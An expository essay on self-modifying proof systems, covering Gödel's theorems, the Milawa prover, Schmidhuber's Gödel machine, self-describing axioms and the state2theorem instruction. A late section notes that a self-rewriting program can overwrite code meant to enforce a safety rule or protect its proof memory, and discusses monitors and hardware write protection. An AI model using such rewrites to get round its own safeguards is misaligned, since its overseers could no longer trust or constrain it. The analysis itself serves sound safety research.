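# Sound self-reference in self-modifying proof systems: from machine state to theorem

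## Proof systems, machine states and what soundness requires

A self-modifying proof system is a computer program that can rewrite its own code but must prove something about itself before each rewrite. The proof covers what the program's memory holds, what its instructions do, and what will happen if it switches to new code. The subject draws on computer science and on mathematical logic, which since Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 has studied what a formal theory can prove about itself. Because the program acts on its theorems, their truth matters a great deal.

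Suppose a program holds a proof checker in its memory. The checker is simple and slow. It accepts a proof only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few elementary rules, so serious proofs get very long. Someone then offers the program a faster checker that covers in one step what the old one covers in thousands. If the program switches and the new checker has a bug that lets through even one false statement, everything the program proves afterwards is suspect, including its proofs about later swaps. Testing gives only limited assurance, because there are infinitely many possible proofs and the bug may affect only one of them. Before switching, the program therefore needs a proof that the new checker never accepts a false statement, and it has only the old checker to check that proof.

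At least one real program works this way. Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his doctorate, completed in 2009. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis describe its core, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, which includes a command that replaces the current proof checker with one the user supplies. The core makes the switch only after it has checked a proof that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a proof of the same formula that the initial checker would accept. Users can repeat this step. Kookamara's *Milawa*, the prover's home page, labels the checkers A, B, C and so on, where A verifies B, B verifies C, and the chain continues up to a final checker that can search for proofs by itself.

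The claim is odd because it is a proof that other proofs exist, and nobody has to write those other proofs out. Moore makes this point explicitly in *Milawa*, a talk on Davis's work. For such a proof to work, the system needs a formula that means "there is a proof of this".

### Formal systems and their own proofs

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, such that a program can check whether a text is a proof. The set of axioms may be infinite, so long as an algorithm can recognise its members. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every formula, under which the formula holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule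 to earlier lines. A program can check a proof by comparing strings, without using the meaning of the formulas.

PA's formulas are about numbers, so how does it get to talk about proofs? Gödel's answer was to give every formula a number. Let the symbol 0 have the code 6 and the symbol = the code 5. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 6, 5, 6. Take the first three primes and raise them to those powers:

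2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 64 × 243 × 15,625 = 243,000,000

A number has only one factorisation into primes, so factoring 243,000,000 recovers the exponents 6, 5, 6 and therefore the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way. A two-line proof whose lines have the codes a and b gets the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. These numbers are enormous for any real proof, but that doesn't matter because nobody needs to compute them.

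A computer needs no extra step to code formulas as numbers, because it stores them as strings of bits, which can be read as binary numbers. In ASCII, the usual code for keyboard characters, 0=0 is the 24 bits 00110000 00111101 00110000.

Once formulas are numbers, the rules of inference are relations between numbers. *Modus ponens*, the rule that leads from φ and "φ implies ψ" to ψ, becomes a calculation on three codes. Checking a whole proof is also a calculation, so there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that is true exactly when p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x. For any two particular numbers p and x, the system proves either Proof(p, x) or its negation. Prefixing Proof(p, x) with "there exists a p such that" gives a formula that expresses provability. Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ", with a subscript such as □_PA when more than one theory is involved.

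Much of the subject depends on keeping φ distinct from □φ. If the system proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can verify the particular proof. The converse formula, "if □φ then φ", is a *reflection principle*. By Löb's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA can prove "if □φ then φ" only where it already proves φ. Milawa's switching rule does not require a reflection principle. It requires a proof that if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ holds for the initial checker, but the proof need not go on to establish φ.

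### Truth, consistency and soundness

Arithmetic is only part of what a self-modifying program must reason about. The rest is the machine. Write s(t) for the machine state, the full contents of memory and registers at time step t. A *state statement* is a formula such as

s_{6:9}(7775555) = '1001'

which says that cells 6 to 9 held the bits 1001 at step 7,775,555. The statement is true if the cells did hold those bits. Whether it is provable is another matter, and depends only on the axioms and the rules.

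A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true in the intended reading, and *consistent* if it never proves both a formula and its negation. Soundness implies consistency, since a formula and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose an engineer writes an axiom that cell 65 always holds a 1, when on the actual machine it always holds a 0. If no other axiom mentions cell 65, the system remains consistent but proves a false statement about the cell. Checking proofs will not reveal the error, because every proof follows correctly from the axioms.

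If the machine now reads cell 65 and adds the result to its theorems, the system will contain "cell 65 held 1 at this step", "cell 65 held 0 at this step" and the fact that 0 is not 1. Together these give a contradiction, which we can write as A and not-A. Let B be any statement. "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" and not-A. A system that proves one contradiction therefore proves every statement in its language, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

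A mathematician who runs into a contradiction stops and looks for the mistake, but a program that only checks whether a proof ends in a formula of a certain shape carries on. Let B be "overwriting this program with zeros is better than leaving it alone". Once the system contains a contradiction, B is a theorem, and so is the same claim for every other possible rewrite. The opposite claims are theorems too, but the program doesn't search for them. Which rewrite it carries out depends only on the order of the search. The proof of a bad rewrite may also be quite short, so a search that favours short proofs can reach it early. Some logics limit the damage by giving up one of the two steps above, but they can prove less as a result.

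### Gödel's two theorems

Suppose the axioms contain no mistakes. There are still limits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out both of them.

**First incompleteness theorem.** Any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Gödel's method mechanically produces such a statement, a formula G for which the system proves "G if and only if not □G", so G is true exactly if it has no proof. Seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication are enough, without induction. Some weaker theories, such as the theory of addition alone, escape the theorem, but a system that can reason about arbitrary programs is far too strong to escape it. The theorem is relative to a system, so adding G as an axiom gives a new system that proves G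 but has an undecided statement of its own.

**Second incompleteness theorem.** No consistent formal system with slightly more arithmetic than that can prove its own consistency.

The formula ¬□(0 = 1), "there is no proof that 0 = 1", expresses a system's consistency. If the system is consistent, it does not prove this formula. An inconsistent system proves every formula (explosion), so if even one formula has no proof, the system is consistent. The system can prove this implication itself, so if it proved ¬□φ for any φ, it would also prove its own consistency. A consistent system therefore never proves ¬□φ for any φ. A program that searches through all the proofs of such a system cannot use the same system to show that the search will never find a particular formula, even an obviously false one.

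The second theorem doesn't rule out proving a system sound from outside it. Myreen and Davis did this for Milawa using HOL4, a theorem prover with a considerably stronger logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 2,000 lines of Lisp follow the logic, and that the software and machine code underneath run the Lisp correctly. A failure in any of these could make Milawa accept a false theorem. They found two minor bugs in the program, but none that affected soundness. Their result depends on HOL4 being sound, and the second theorem applies to HOL4's logic too.

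The second incompleteness theorem also gives a more worrying example of a consistent system that proves something false, because this one does not depend on an engineer's mistake. The system is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this system, because a contradiction from the extra axiom would give PA a proof of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. Yet the system proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and no such number exists. Checking numbers one at a time within the system never exposes the error, because for each number the system correctly proves that it does not code such a proof.

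Suppose a program goes through the proofs of PA one after another and halts when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The new system proves that this program halts, but it actually runs forever. A machine that reasons in the new system could prove that the plan "run this search to the end, then do the useful work" gets the useful work done, adopt the plan, and then search forever without starting the work.

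If a consistent system proves a statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is a finite calculation, the statement is true. If it were false, some number would fail the test, and the system could prove this by calculation, contradicting itself. Consistency gives no such guarantee for statements of the form "some number passes this test", such as "this program eventually halts". Logicians call a system *1-consistent* if it proves no false statement of this second kind, which is a partial form of soundness. This matters for a program that replaces its own parts, because "the new search routine will return an answer" is a claim that a program halts.

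### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a program of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines* as a general problem solver. Its initial software has two parts, a *solver* and a *proof searcher*. The solver interacts with the environment by any method the designer likes, and may do so quite poorly. The proof searcher generates pairs, each containing a candidate program for rewriting the machine's software and a proof. It looks for a proof of a *target theorem*, which is roughly the claim that running this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The proof must show which utility is higher but need not calculate either. Schmidhuber's example is close to the case of the faster checker. If a small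 change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the moment it takes.

Because of the first incompleteness theorem, such a machine will miss some good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He adds that humans could not do much about those cases either, but this is open to doubt, since people often adopt improvements without proof. This kind of failure is safe because the machine continues as before.

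The paper's theorem that the machine's rewrites are optimal assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent, but this assumption looks too weak. A consistent system can still prove false theorems, as the two examples above show, and the machine would act on a false target theorem just as it would on a true one, making a bad rewrite. Consistency is enough if the lifetime is finite and known, the environment is fully predictable and the axioms describe all of it correctly, because a target theorem then comes down to a finite calculation. Otherwise, the argument needs soundness, at least for target theorems.

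Anyone who wants to build such a machine, or to say what it guarantees, then has the following work to do:

1. Write axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the machine's own starting program, without going round in a circle.
2. Turn bits in memory into theorems, so that the machine can use what it reads as well as what it derives.
3. Keep those theorems true while the machine runs on and changes the cells it is reading.
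4. Prove that a particular rewrite is worth making, and make it before the moment that the proof refers to has passed.
5. Justify a rewrite that produces a program which will itself act on proofs. When the old and new programs use the same theory, Löb's theorem gets in the way.
6. Find a way round that obstacle, by moving through a sequence of theories, changing the logic or settling for probabilities.
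7. Look at how working proof assistants handle proofs about proofs, and work out what each guarantee costs.

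## Describing the machine in its own axioms

Before a program can prove that a rewrite is worth making, it has to work out what its own machine will do next, so it needs axioms that describe the machine. Schmidhuber models a machine that runs in steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until T, the last step of its life. Around it is an environment, whose condition at step t is Env(t). One rule links each step to the next:

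s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)), for t > 1

The *transition function* F takes the machine state and the condition of the environment, and gives the machine state one step later. On an ordinary computer, F is what the circuits do in one cycle. F never changes, though the environment may behave randomly and react to the machine's outputs.

Within s, the variable *time* holds the step number, x holds inputs, y holds outputs and p holds the software. So the software is part of the state, but F is not. A rewrite changes the bits in p, and the machine behaves differently because F is acting on different bits. The axioms about F hold for both the old program and the new one, so the machine can reason about programs it has never run. Schmidhuber allows the machine to spend ten years building itself a faster computer, which would presumably have to count as part of the environment because F is fixed.

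### The six kinds of axiom

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with six kinds of axiom. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same six to map a self-improvement program for language models onto his design.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How s changes from one step to the next | The instruction-pointer axiom below |
| Reward | What each instruction costs and what each input is worth | Total reward rises by 3 whenever cells 17 to 18 receive the input 11 |
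| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, calculus, probability and operations on strings of bits | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The bits in memory at step 1 | s_{7:9}(1) = '010' |
| Utility | The goal | The expected sum of future rewards |

Written out, the usual goal is

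u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by the probability distribution μ. The sum starts at the current step, so rewards the machine has already collected don't count. The designer doesn't need to know μ, only a set of distributions that contains it.

Together, the axioms yield theorems about the future. In Schmidhuber's example, if five memory cells and five input cells hold certain bits now, then in fewer than 15,597 steps, six input cells will hold 011011 with probability above 0.998.

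The environment axioms are the hardest to get right, because an engineer can build hardware to fit its axioms but has to take the environment as it is. Schmidhuber argues that scientists can express anything they assume about an environment as axioms, since otherwise they could not write papers about it. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) adds that even an uncomputable environment is no fundamental obstacle, because a finite text can describe an uncomputable object. Designers can therefore write their assumptions down, but those assumptions may still be false.

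### One hardware axiom in detail

An instruction pointer is a register that holds the address of the next instruction. Schmidhuber's example puts a 64-bit pointer in cells 1 to 64, and cell 65 holds a 1 when the program should jump to some other address:

∀t ∀n: [n < 2⁶⁴ − 1 ∧ n > 0 ∧ t > 1 ∧ t < T ∧ string2num(s_{1:64}(t)) = n ∧ s_{65}(t) = '0'] → string2num(s_{1:64}(t+1)) = n + 1

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The function string2num turns a string of bits into a number. If the pointer holds 5,000 at step 900 and cell 65 holds 0, the axiom implies that the pointer holds 5,001 at step 901.

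The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the condition n < 2⁶⁴ − 1 excludes the one case in which adding 1 would overflow. The condition t < T is needed because no step follows the last one. Jumps need their own axiom, and so does every other part of the memory.

The condition t > 1 looks like a slip for t ≥ 1. It leaves out the move from step 1 to step 2, so a proof that relies on this axiom cannot carry the pointer's starting value past step 1. The condition t > 1 is right for the transition rule, which relates t to t − 1, but this axiom relates t to t + 1. The 2009 version has the same condition. The slip does not affect soundness, since a gap in the axioms only means that the system proves less.

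### A machine of four bits

A toy machine makes it possible to follow a whole derivation. It has four cells and no environment. Cell 1 is the pointer, cell 2 holds a data bit, and cells 3 and 4 hold the program, with one instruction in each. When the pointer is 0, the current instruction is the bit in cell 3, and when the pointer is 1, it is the bit in cell 4. The hardware axioms are three rules that hold for every t from 1 to T − 1:

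- **Pointer rule:** cell 1 changes to its opposite.
- **Flip rule:** if the current instruction is 1, cell 2 changes to its opposite, and cells 3 and 4 stay the same.
- **Copy rule:** if the current instruction is 0, the bit in cell 2 is also the next bit in cell 3, and cells 2 and 4 stay the same.

The initial-state axiom is s_{1:4}(1) = '0110'.

At step 1 the pointer is 0, so the current instruction is the 1 in cell 3. The flip rule changes the data bit from 1 to 0 and leaves the program as 10. The pointer rule sets cell 1 to 1. This proves s_{1:4}(2) = '1010'.

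At step 2 the pointer is 1, so the current instruction is the 0 in cell 4. By the copy rule, cell 3 takes the value of cell 2, which is 0, and cells 2 and 4 don't change. The pointer goes back to 0. This proves s_{1:4}(3) = '0000'.

The machine has overwritten its own first instruction, and the proof handled this like any other change of memory. The proof also used the clauses in the rules that state what stays the same. Without them, the derivation could not continue, because nothing would follow about cell 4 at step 2. Having to write down everything that an action leaves unchanged is a well-known nuisance in this kind of reasoning, and AI researchers call it the frame problem.

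A proof that works forward one step at a time is as long as the run, but induction can shorten it. If cells 2 to 4 all hold 0 at some step, the current instruction is 0 wherever the pointer is, and copying a 0 over a 0 leaves all three cells unchanged. So from step 3 on, only the pointer changes. A useful proof about a large program has to work like this, because it must cover billions of future steps without going through them all. For facts about the present, the machine can instead read its memory and add the contents as an observation theorem.

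### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the memory at step 1, which includes the axioms themselves. Case, in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, sets out the obvious objection that a machine containing a complete model of itself must also contain a model of that model, and so on without end.

A written list of the machine's axioms would never fit in its memory. In ASCII, s_{7:9}(1)='010' takes 16 characters, or 128 bits, to describe 3 bits of memory. The machine instead uses a routine that produces each axiom when it is needed. In Schmidhuber's design, the instruction get-axiom(n) adds the n-th axiom to the current proof. For the initial state, he points out that software may include a program that can print the software.

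This one-line program in the language Python prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The program has 41 characters, 21 of which form the string between the outer quotation marks. The string is a template for the whole program, with a gap, %r, where the string itself belongs. The final command builds the full 41-character text by filling the gap with a quoted copy of the string and turning the double percent sign into a single one. The program therefore uses the same 21 characters both as a template and as the text that goes into it.

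Printing is only one thing to do with the result. This version measures it instead:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 51, which is its own length.

The *recursion theorem*, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, covers every such case. Whatever computation someone wants to carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries it out on its own text. As Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, recounts, Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short note. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives a proof that needs no formulas. Let A be the task, which takes a program's text and some further input w. Write a program B that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of this new program:

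*Run M on M's own text and call the result r. Then do task A with r and w.*

Now run B on its own text. The output is a program R:

*Run B on B's own text and call the result r. Then do task A with r and w.*

When R starts, it runs B on B's text, which produces r, the text of R. R then does task A on its own text. R contains B but no copy of R, so there is no regress. As Fenner puts it, a machine spends the first part of its run working out its own description, rather than starting with it on its tape. According to Case, in any natural programming language, R's running time is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the task's own running time and the length of the task's program.

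The theorem supplies the program's text, which Case compares to a wiring diagram. Facts about the program's behaviour, such as "this program computes an increasing function", must still be proved, which requires correct axioms as well as the text.

A more serious kind of circularity would arise if an axiom asserted that all the axioms were true, because the system would then be relying on its own axioms to establish their truth. The initial-state axioms don't assert this. For example, s_{7:9}(1) = '010' only gives the bits in cells 7 to 9. Those cells may well hold part of the code for some axiom, but whether the statement about their bits is true doesn't depend on whether that axiom is true. *The New AI* likewise describes an axiom scheme that covers the software containing the scheme itself, with no circular argument.

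Some programming languages let code inspect and change the interpreter that runs it, which in turn runs on another interpreter, and in theory this tower has no top. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who was then working on a Gödel machine implementation, objects that the rules for such a machine as a whole would have to be unfounded or circular. His system, Sleight, gives the effect of the tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. His next task was to encode Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight runs. In Schmidhuber's model, the fixed function F plays the role of Sleight's interpreter, because nothing in the model runs underneath it.

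### The initial-state axioms after a rewrite

Every state statement includes a time, so a true theorem stays true as the machine changes. The toy machine's initial-state axiom gives cell 3 the value 1 at step 1, which remains true even though the cell holds 0 at step 3. Without a time, the statement "cell 3 holds 1" would be true at steps 1 and 2 but false at step 3. A system that used such statements would have to keep withdrawing theorems, along with everything it had derived from them.

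The routine that produces the axiom, however, may produce a false one after a rewrite. This is an inference from Schmidhuber's design, since his account of the initial-state axioms does not cover what happens to them after a rewrite. The axioms are part of the initial software p(1), and a rewrite may overwrite any part of p. Suppose the routine answers requests about step 1 by reading the cells' current contents. Its answers are correct as long as nothing has changed those cells. On the toy machine at step 3, it would produce s_{1:4}(1) = '0000', which is false.

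Comparing predictions with the current memory would not reveal the mistake. Starting from 0000, the hardware rules give 1000 at step 2 and 0000 at step 3. This matches the memory at step 3, so the false history is wrong only about the past. But if an earlier proof had used the true axiom, the system would now contain a contradiction.

A routine like the self-printing program does not read the old cells, but it is also made of bits in p, so a rewrite can damage it. One way to preserve the information is to keep the routine, or a copy of the original software, in memory that the rewrite leaves unchanged. That memory is then unavailable for anything else for as long as the machine runs.

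Another option is to move the starting point. Before the rewrite takes effect, the machine proves a state statement for a later step and uses it as the new base. For the toy machine, s_{1:4}(3) = '0000' is enough to predict everything from then on. Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them. The machine loses some information about its past this way, since 1000 and 1010 both lead to 0000 and the state at step 3 doesn't show which came before. A machine whose goal counts only future rewards may not need that information, but old inputs can still be valuable evidence about the environment.

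Deleting the initial-state axioms would also be safe, in that it adds no false theorems, but the new program could prove less about itself. A rewrite must not leave in place a routine that still outputs statements about step 1 after the bits they describe have changed. In principle the target theorem guards against this, because its proof must account for everything the new program will do, including bad decisions based on false axioms, but that is a lot for a proof to cover.

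### When the hardware does not fit the axioms

Schmidhuber is right that axioms can completely describe any abstract hardware model, but he acknowledges that physical hardware is error-prone. A hardware axiom that begins "for all t" is false if the circuits depart from it even once. Even for a very good chip that makes one error in 10¹⁸ steps, the axiom is false over a long enough life. Error-correcting memory makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should prove only that statements hold with some probability.

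Permanent faults do more damage. Suppose cell 3 of the toy machine is stuck at 1, so that copying a 0 into it has no effect. The axioms still give 0000 at step 3, but the real machine is in state 0010. It then goes to 1110, returns to its starting state of 0110, and repeats these four states for ever. The system proves that the data bit is 0 at every step from step 2 on, although on the real machine the bit is wrong half of the time. If the goal is to keep that bit at 0, the system also proves that no rewrite can improve on the current program.

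Checking the proofs does not reveal a false axiom about the machine, just as it does not reveal any other false axiom. The error also affects both sides of any comparison between an old program and a new one, because the machine predicts both from the same rules.

Some mismatches are deliberate. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses (hidden malicious code). He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, that had been compromised in a way nobody could detect by examining its source. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his warning that he could just as well have picked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode (the lowest layer of program inside a processor), and that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels.

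Whether a Gödel machine's axioms are true depends on which layer they describe. If the designers derive the initial-state axioms from source code, a compromised compiler makes those axioms false from the start. Reading the bits from memory avoids this problem, but tampered microcode still makes the axioms false, because the real transition function is then not the F they specify. A proof that the machine code is correct, like the one Myreen and Davis gave for Milawa, also depends on a model of the processor.

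The machine may find a fault by reading its memory. On the toy machine with the stuck cell, it would read a 1 in cell 3 at step 3 after proving that the cell holds 0. But adding that reading to the theorems would make the system inconsistent. A designer could add a monitor that stops the machine when a reading disagrees with a derived statement. The monitor would catch errors only in cells whose contents the machine has both predicted and read, and it would run on the same faulty hardware.

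## Turning memory contents into a theorem

Deriving the toy machine's memory at step 3 took two rounds of reasoning from the axioms. On a machine that has run for seven million steps, the same method takes seven million rounds. It also fails at the first input, because the hardware axioms don't specify what the environment sends. Schmidhuber's design therefore includes an instruction, state2theorem(m, n), that reads cells m to n and adds their contents to the current proof. The new line is an observation theorem, a state statement that the machine has read from memory instead of deriving. An ordinary proof contains only axioms and their consequences, so this instruction needs its own justification.

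### The instructions that write a proof

The proof searcher runs short programs called *proof techniques*, each of which builds a proof in a reserved part of memory named *proof*. A proof technique can read any part of the machine state, including the inputs and the proof searcher's code. It has scratch memory for temporary results, but it can change *proof* only through four instructions.

| Instruction | Effect on *proof* | If the call is invalid |
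|---|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the n-th axiom | Adds nothing |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies inference rule k to theorems m and n and adds the result | The test of this proof technique stops |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Adds the contents of cells m to n, with a time | Adds nothing |
| delete-theorem(m) | Removes theorem m | Not specified |

Two more instructions, set-switchprog and check, handle the candidate rewrite and add nothing to *proof*. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* has the same instructions except delete-theorem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) still use the basic set in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, where they build a proof searcher from get-axiom, apply-rule and state2theorem.

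The toy machine has no room for a proof, so suppose that the proof sits in extra cells that don't affect the original four, and that reading takes no time. At step 3, a proof technique could do the following:

1. state2theorem(1, 4) adds s_{1:4}(3) = '0000'.
2. get-axiom adds the copy rule, which applies because the current instruction is 0.
3. apply-rule combines these two lines and adds s_{2:4}(4) = '000'.

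A full proof has a few more lines, which extract single bits from strings and determine the current instruction. None of them refers to step 1 or step 2, so the proof would work even if the machine had lost its initial-state axioms.

If state2theorem cannot read the cells, the proof technique continues without that line, and later instructions may use the wrong theorem because they refer to theorems by number, in order of creation. In the example, the copy rule would become theorem 1, and a later call that refers to theorem 2 would get some other line or none. Any line that apply-rule then adds still follows from lines in the proof, so it is true if they are, but it may be useless. A proof technique can guard against this by reading *proof* to check whether the observation was added.

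With delete-theorem, a long proof doesn't have to fit in memory at once. After a deletion, apply-rule can no longer use the deleted theorem, but lines derived from it stay. The list of theorems left in *proof* may therefore not be a proof in the textbook sense, because some supporting lines are gone. These gaps don't matter while the machine is running, because apply-rule checks each inference as it makes it, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to check the proof later.

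### What state2theorem does

A call to state2theorem(m, n) has five steps:

1. Check that m and n are in the proper range, so that they pick out real cells.
2. Check, by a fixed procedure in the initial software, that the cells will not change while the rest of the routine reads them.
3. Read the clock to get a time label, t₁.
4. Read the bits, z.
5. Add the formula s_{m:n}(t₁) = z to *proof*.

If either check fails, the call has no further effect. The second check is there because, as Steunebrink told MIRI, automated reasoning commonly assumes that its data do not change while it runs.

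In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at step 7,770,000 and gets

s_{6:9}(7775555) = '1001'

The label is 5,555 steps later than the call. The routine uses those steps for the initial check and for reading the clock, which takes time because the clock is also in memory. A time of about 7.8 million has 23 binary digits, and the hardware changes at least one of them at every step. The routine reads the leading digits and must ensure that its label is recent and later than the start of the call.

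The label must come from the period in which the cells stay fixed, but it doesn't have to be the exact moment at which the routine read them, so the clock reading can be slightly imprecise. For example, if cells 6 to 9 hold 1001 from step 7,770,000 until the routine finishes, every label in that stretch gives a true theorem.

To produce the finished theorem, the routine replaces each of the letters m, n, t₁ and z with the name of a particular value, such as the numeral 7775555 or the quoted string '1001'. As with the initial-state axioms, the theorem's text is far longer than the bits it describes, so the machine can only read itself in parts.

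### Why the machine may accept what it has not derived

Schmidhuber justifies this on the grounds that the computation so far has already demonstrated that the theorem is true. A derivation from the initial state works out, step by step, what the transition function F does to the memory, while the hardware applies F directly. If the hardware axioms are correct, both give the same bits, and reading them from the hardware usually takes far less computation.

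Suppose a derivation needs 10 lines for each machine step and the machine takes 100 steps to write a line. Deriving one step then takes 1,000 real steps. Deriving the contents of cells 6 to 9 at step 7,775,555 would take about 7.8 billion steps, compared with the 5,555 in Schmidhuber's example. The result would be billions of steps out of date by the time it was finished. Starting from a fresh reading would not let the derivation catch up, because the machine runs 1,000 steps for every step derived. To prove something about a future state before reaching it, the machine needs a shortcut, such as the induction in the previous section.

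The machine can read a program's output from memory, but it needs a proof to establish what that output means. Suppose the solver tests whether 2,147,483,647 is prime by dividing it by every odd number from 3 up to its square root, which takes about 23,000 divisions, and then puts a 1 in cell 200. The observation theorem is that cell 200 held a 1 at a certain step. To conclude that 2,147,483,647 is prime, the machine also needs a proof that this program outputs 1 only for primes, along with the fact that it ran on this number. The machine has to prove the general theorem about the program only once. After that, each run needs a couple of observations and a few lines of logic, and none of the 23,000 divisions has to appear in the proof.

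Reading memory is usually the only way to establish what an input was. The environment axioms may limit what the environment can send, but unless they determine it completely, the machine can't derive the actual bits from them. Without observation theorems, a Gödel machine could prove what it should do if a sensor showed a 1, but not that the sensor showed a 1.

Many useful theorems have more than one condition, and the machine may have to read each separately. Schmidhuber's prediction of an input within 15,597 steps requires five memory cells and five input cells to hold certain bits *at the same step*. Suppose one call reads the memory cells with the label 7,775,555 and another reads the input cells with the label 7,781,200. The machine cannot simply combine the two resulting theorems, because they describe different steps.

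In this design, the input cells can change only after a program executes an instruction that requests an input. If the machine can prove that no program executed that instruction between the two labels, the input cells held the same bits at step 7,775,555 as well, and the prediction applies. The proof must also cover the solver's code, because the solver shares the machine's time with the proof searcher. The second reading has also used 5,645 of the 15,597 steps, so the predicted input may already have come and gone.

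### The conditions for soundness

Schmidhuber claims that these instructions make it impossible to put an incorrect theorem into *proof*. If "incorrect" means false, the claim depends on four conditions:

- The axioms are true, and the inference rules lead only from true statements to true statements.
- Cells m to n really did hold z at step t₁.
- The text that state2theorem adds names those cells, that step and those bits correctly.
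- Nothing except the four instructions writes to *proof*.

The condition on names is easy to overlook. Suppose cells 6 to 9 hold 0010, and the routine converts this to a number and back, losing the leading zeros. It then adds the theorem s_{6:9}(7775555) = '10'. The routine read the right cells at the right time, but the theorem is false because a four-bit string cannot equal a two-bit string. This follows from the axioms for strings, so the system is now inconsistent.

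Given the four conditions, every line in *proof* is true. The argument is an induction on the number of instructions that have run, which is the same as the length of the proof if nothing has gone wrong and the machine has deleted nothing. At the start of each proof technique's test, the machine resets *proof* to the empty string, so there are no false lines. Now suppose that every line is true after some number of instructions, and consider the next one:

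- get-axiom adds an axiom, which is true by assumption.
- apply-rule adds something that follows from two true lines by a rule that preserves truth. If the rule does not apply, it adds nothing.
- state2theorem adds a statement that correctly names bits the cells really held, or it adds nothing.
- delete-theorem removes a line, and the other lines are as true as they were before.

No other instruction can change *proof*, so every line is still true. The induction also relies on the time labels, which keep old observations true as the memory changes.

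Logicians prove the soundness of ordinary logic in much the same way. The University of Waterloo's lecture *Soundness Theorem* proves it for first-order logic by induction on the line number of the proof. The usual theorem covers every interpretation of the symbols, while the argument about the Gödel machine concerns only one, the machine's actual run, so the argument can include state2theorem, whose output would be false in many other interpretations.

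The initial software ensures that nothing else writes to *proof*, but a rewrite can replace that software. Zhang and colleagues study a kind of program that they show is equivalent to a Gödel machine in its rewrites. They prove that some sequence of changes to such a program can overwrite any region of its code, including a region meant to enforce a safety rule. Unconditional protection has to come from outside the program, for example from hardware that the program can't alter. A designer who wants the induction to hold after every possible rewrite would therefore have to build write protection for *proof* into the hardware. Otherwise, the proof of the target theorem has to ensure that *proof* stays protected.

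The induction is an argument made from outside the machine, but the machine can carry out part of it. From the hardware axioms and the code of state2theorem, it may be able to prove that whenever this routine adds a text naming m, n, t and z, cells m to n held z at step t. Such a proof would also let the machine replace the routine with a faster one. Extending the claim to everything in *proof* requires a reflection principle, because the machine would have to infer φ from a stored proof of φ.

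### How observations enlarge the theory

Let A be the machine's axioms, and let O be the observation theorems that a proof uses. Since the lines in O need not follow from A, the proof as a whole is a proof from A plus O. By a standard result of logic, the deduction theorem, this is equivalent to a proof from A alone of the statement

if O, then φ

where φ is the last line and O stands for all the observations joined by "and". In the toy example, O is s_{1:4}(3) = '0000' and φ is s_{2:4}(4) = '000'. The hardware rules prove that *if* the four cells hold 0000 at step 3, cells 2 to 4 hold 000 at step 4. This would be just as true on a machine of the same kind that never reached the state 0000. The conditional statement belongs to the hardware, and only the observation belongs to this particular run.

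If A describes the initial state completely and there are no inputs or random events, A already proves everything the machine could correctly observe about its own cells. Adding the observations O then makes proofs shorter but produces no new theorems. Once the environment sends something that A doesn't determine, A plus O is strictly stronger than A, and each such reading strengthens it further, even though the axioms in A stay the same.

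Two Gödel machines with identical axioms will therefore have different theories if they receive different inputs. Suppose one reads 1001 in cells 6 to 9 at step 7,775,555, and the other reads 0110. Each theorem is true of its own machine, but pooling them produces a contradiction because s_{6:9}(7775555) doesn't specify a machine. To share observations safely, the machines need to add a machine label to the notation. They can share the conditional theorems unchanged, as long as they have the same A.

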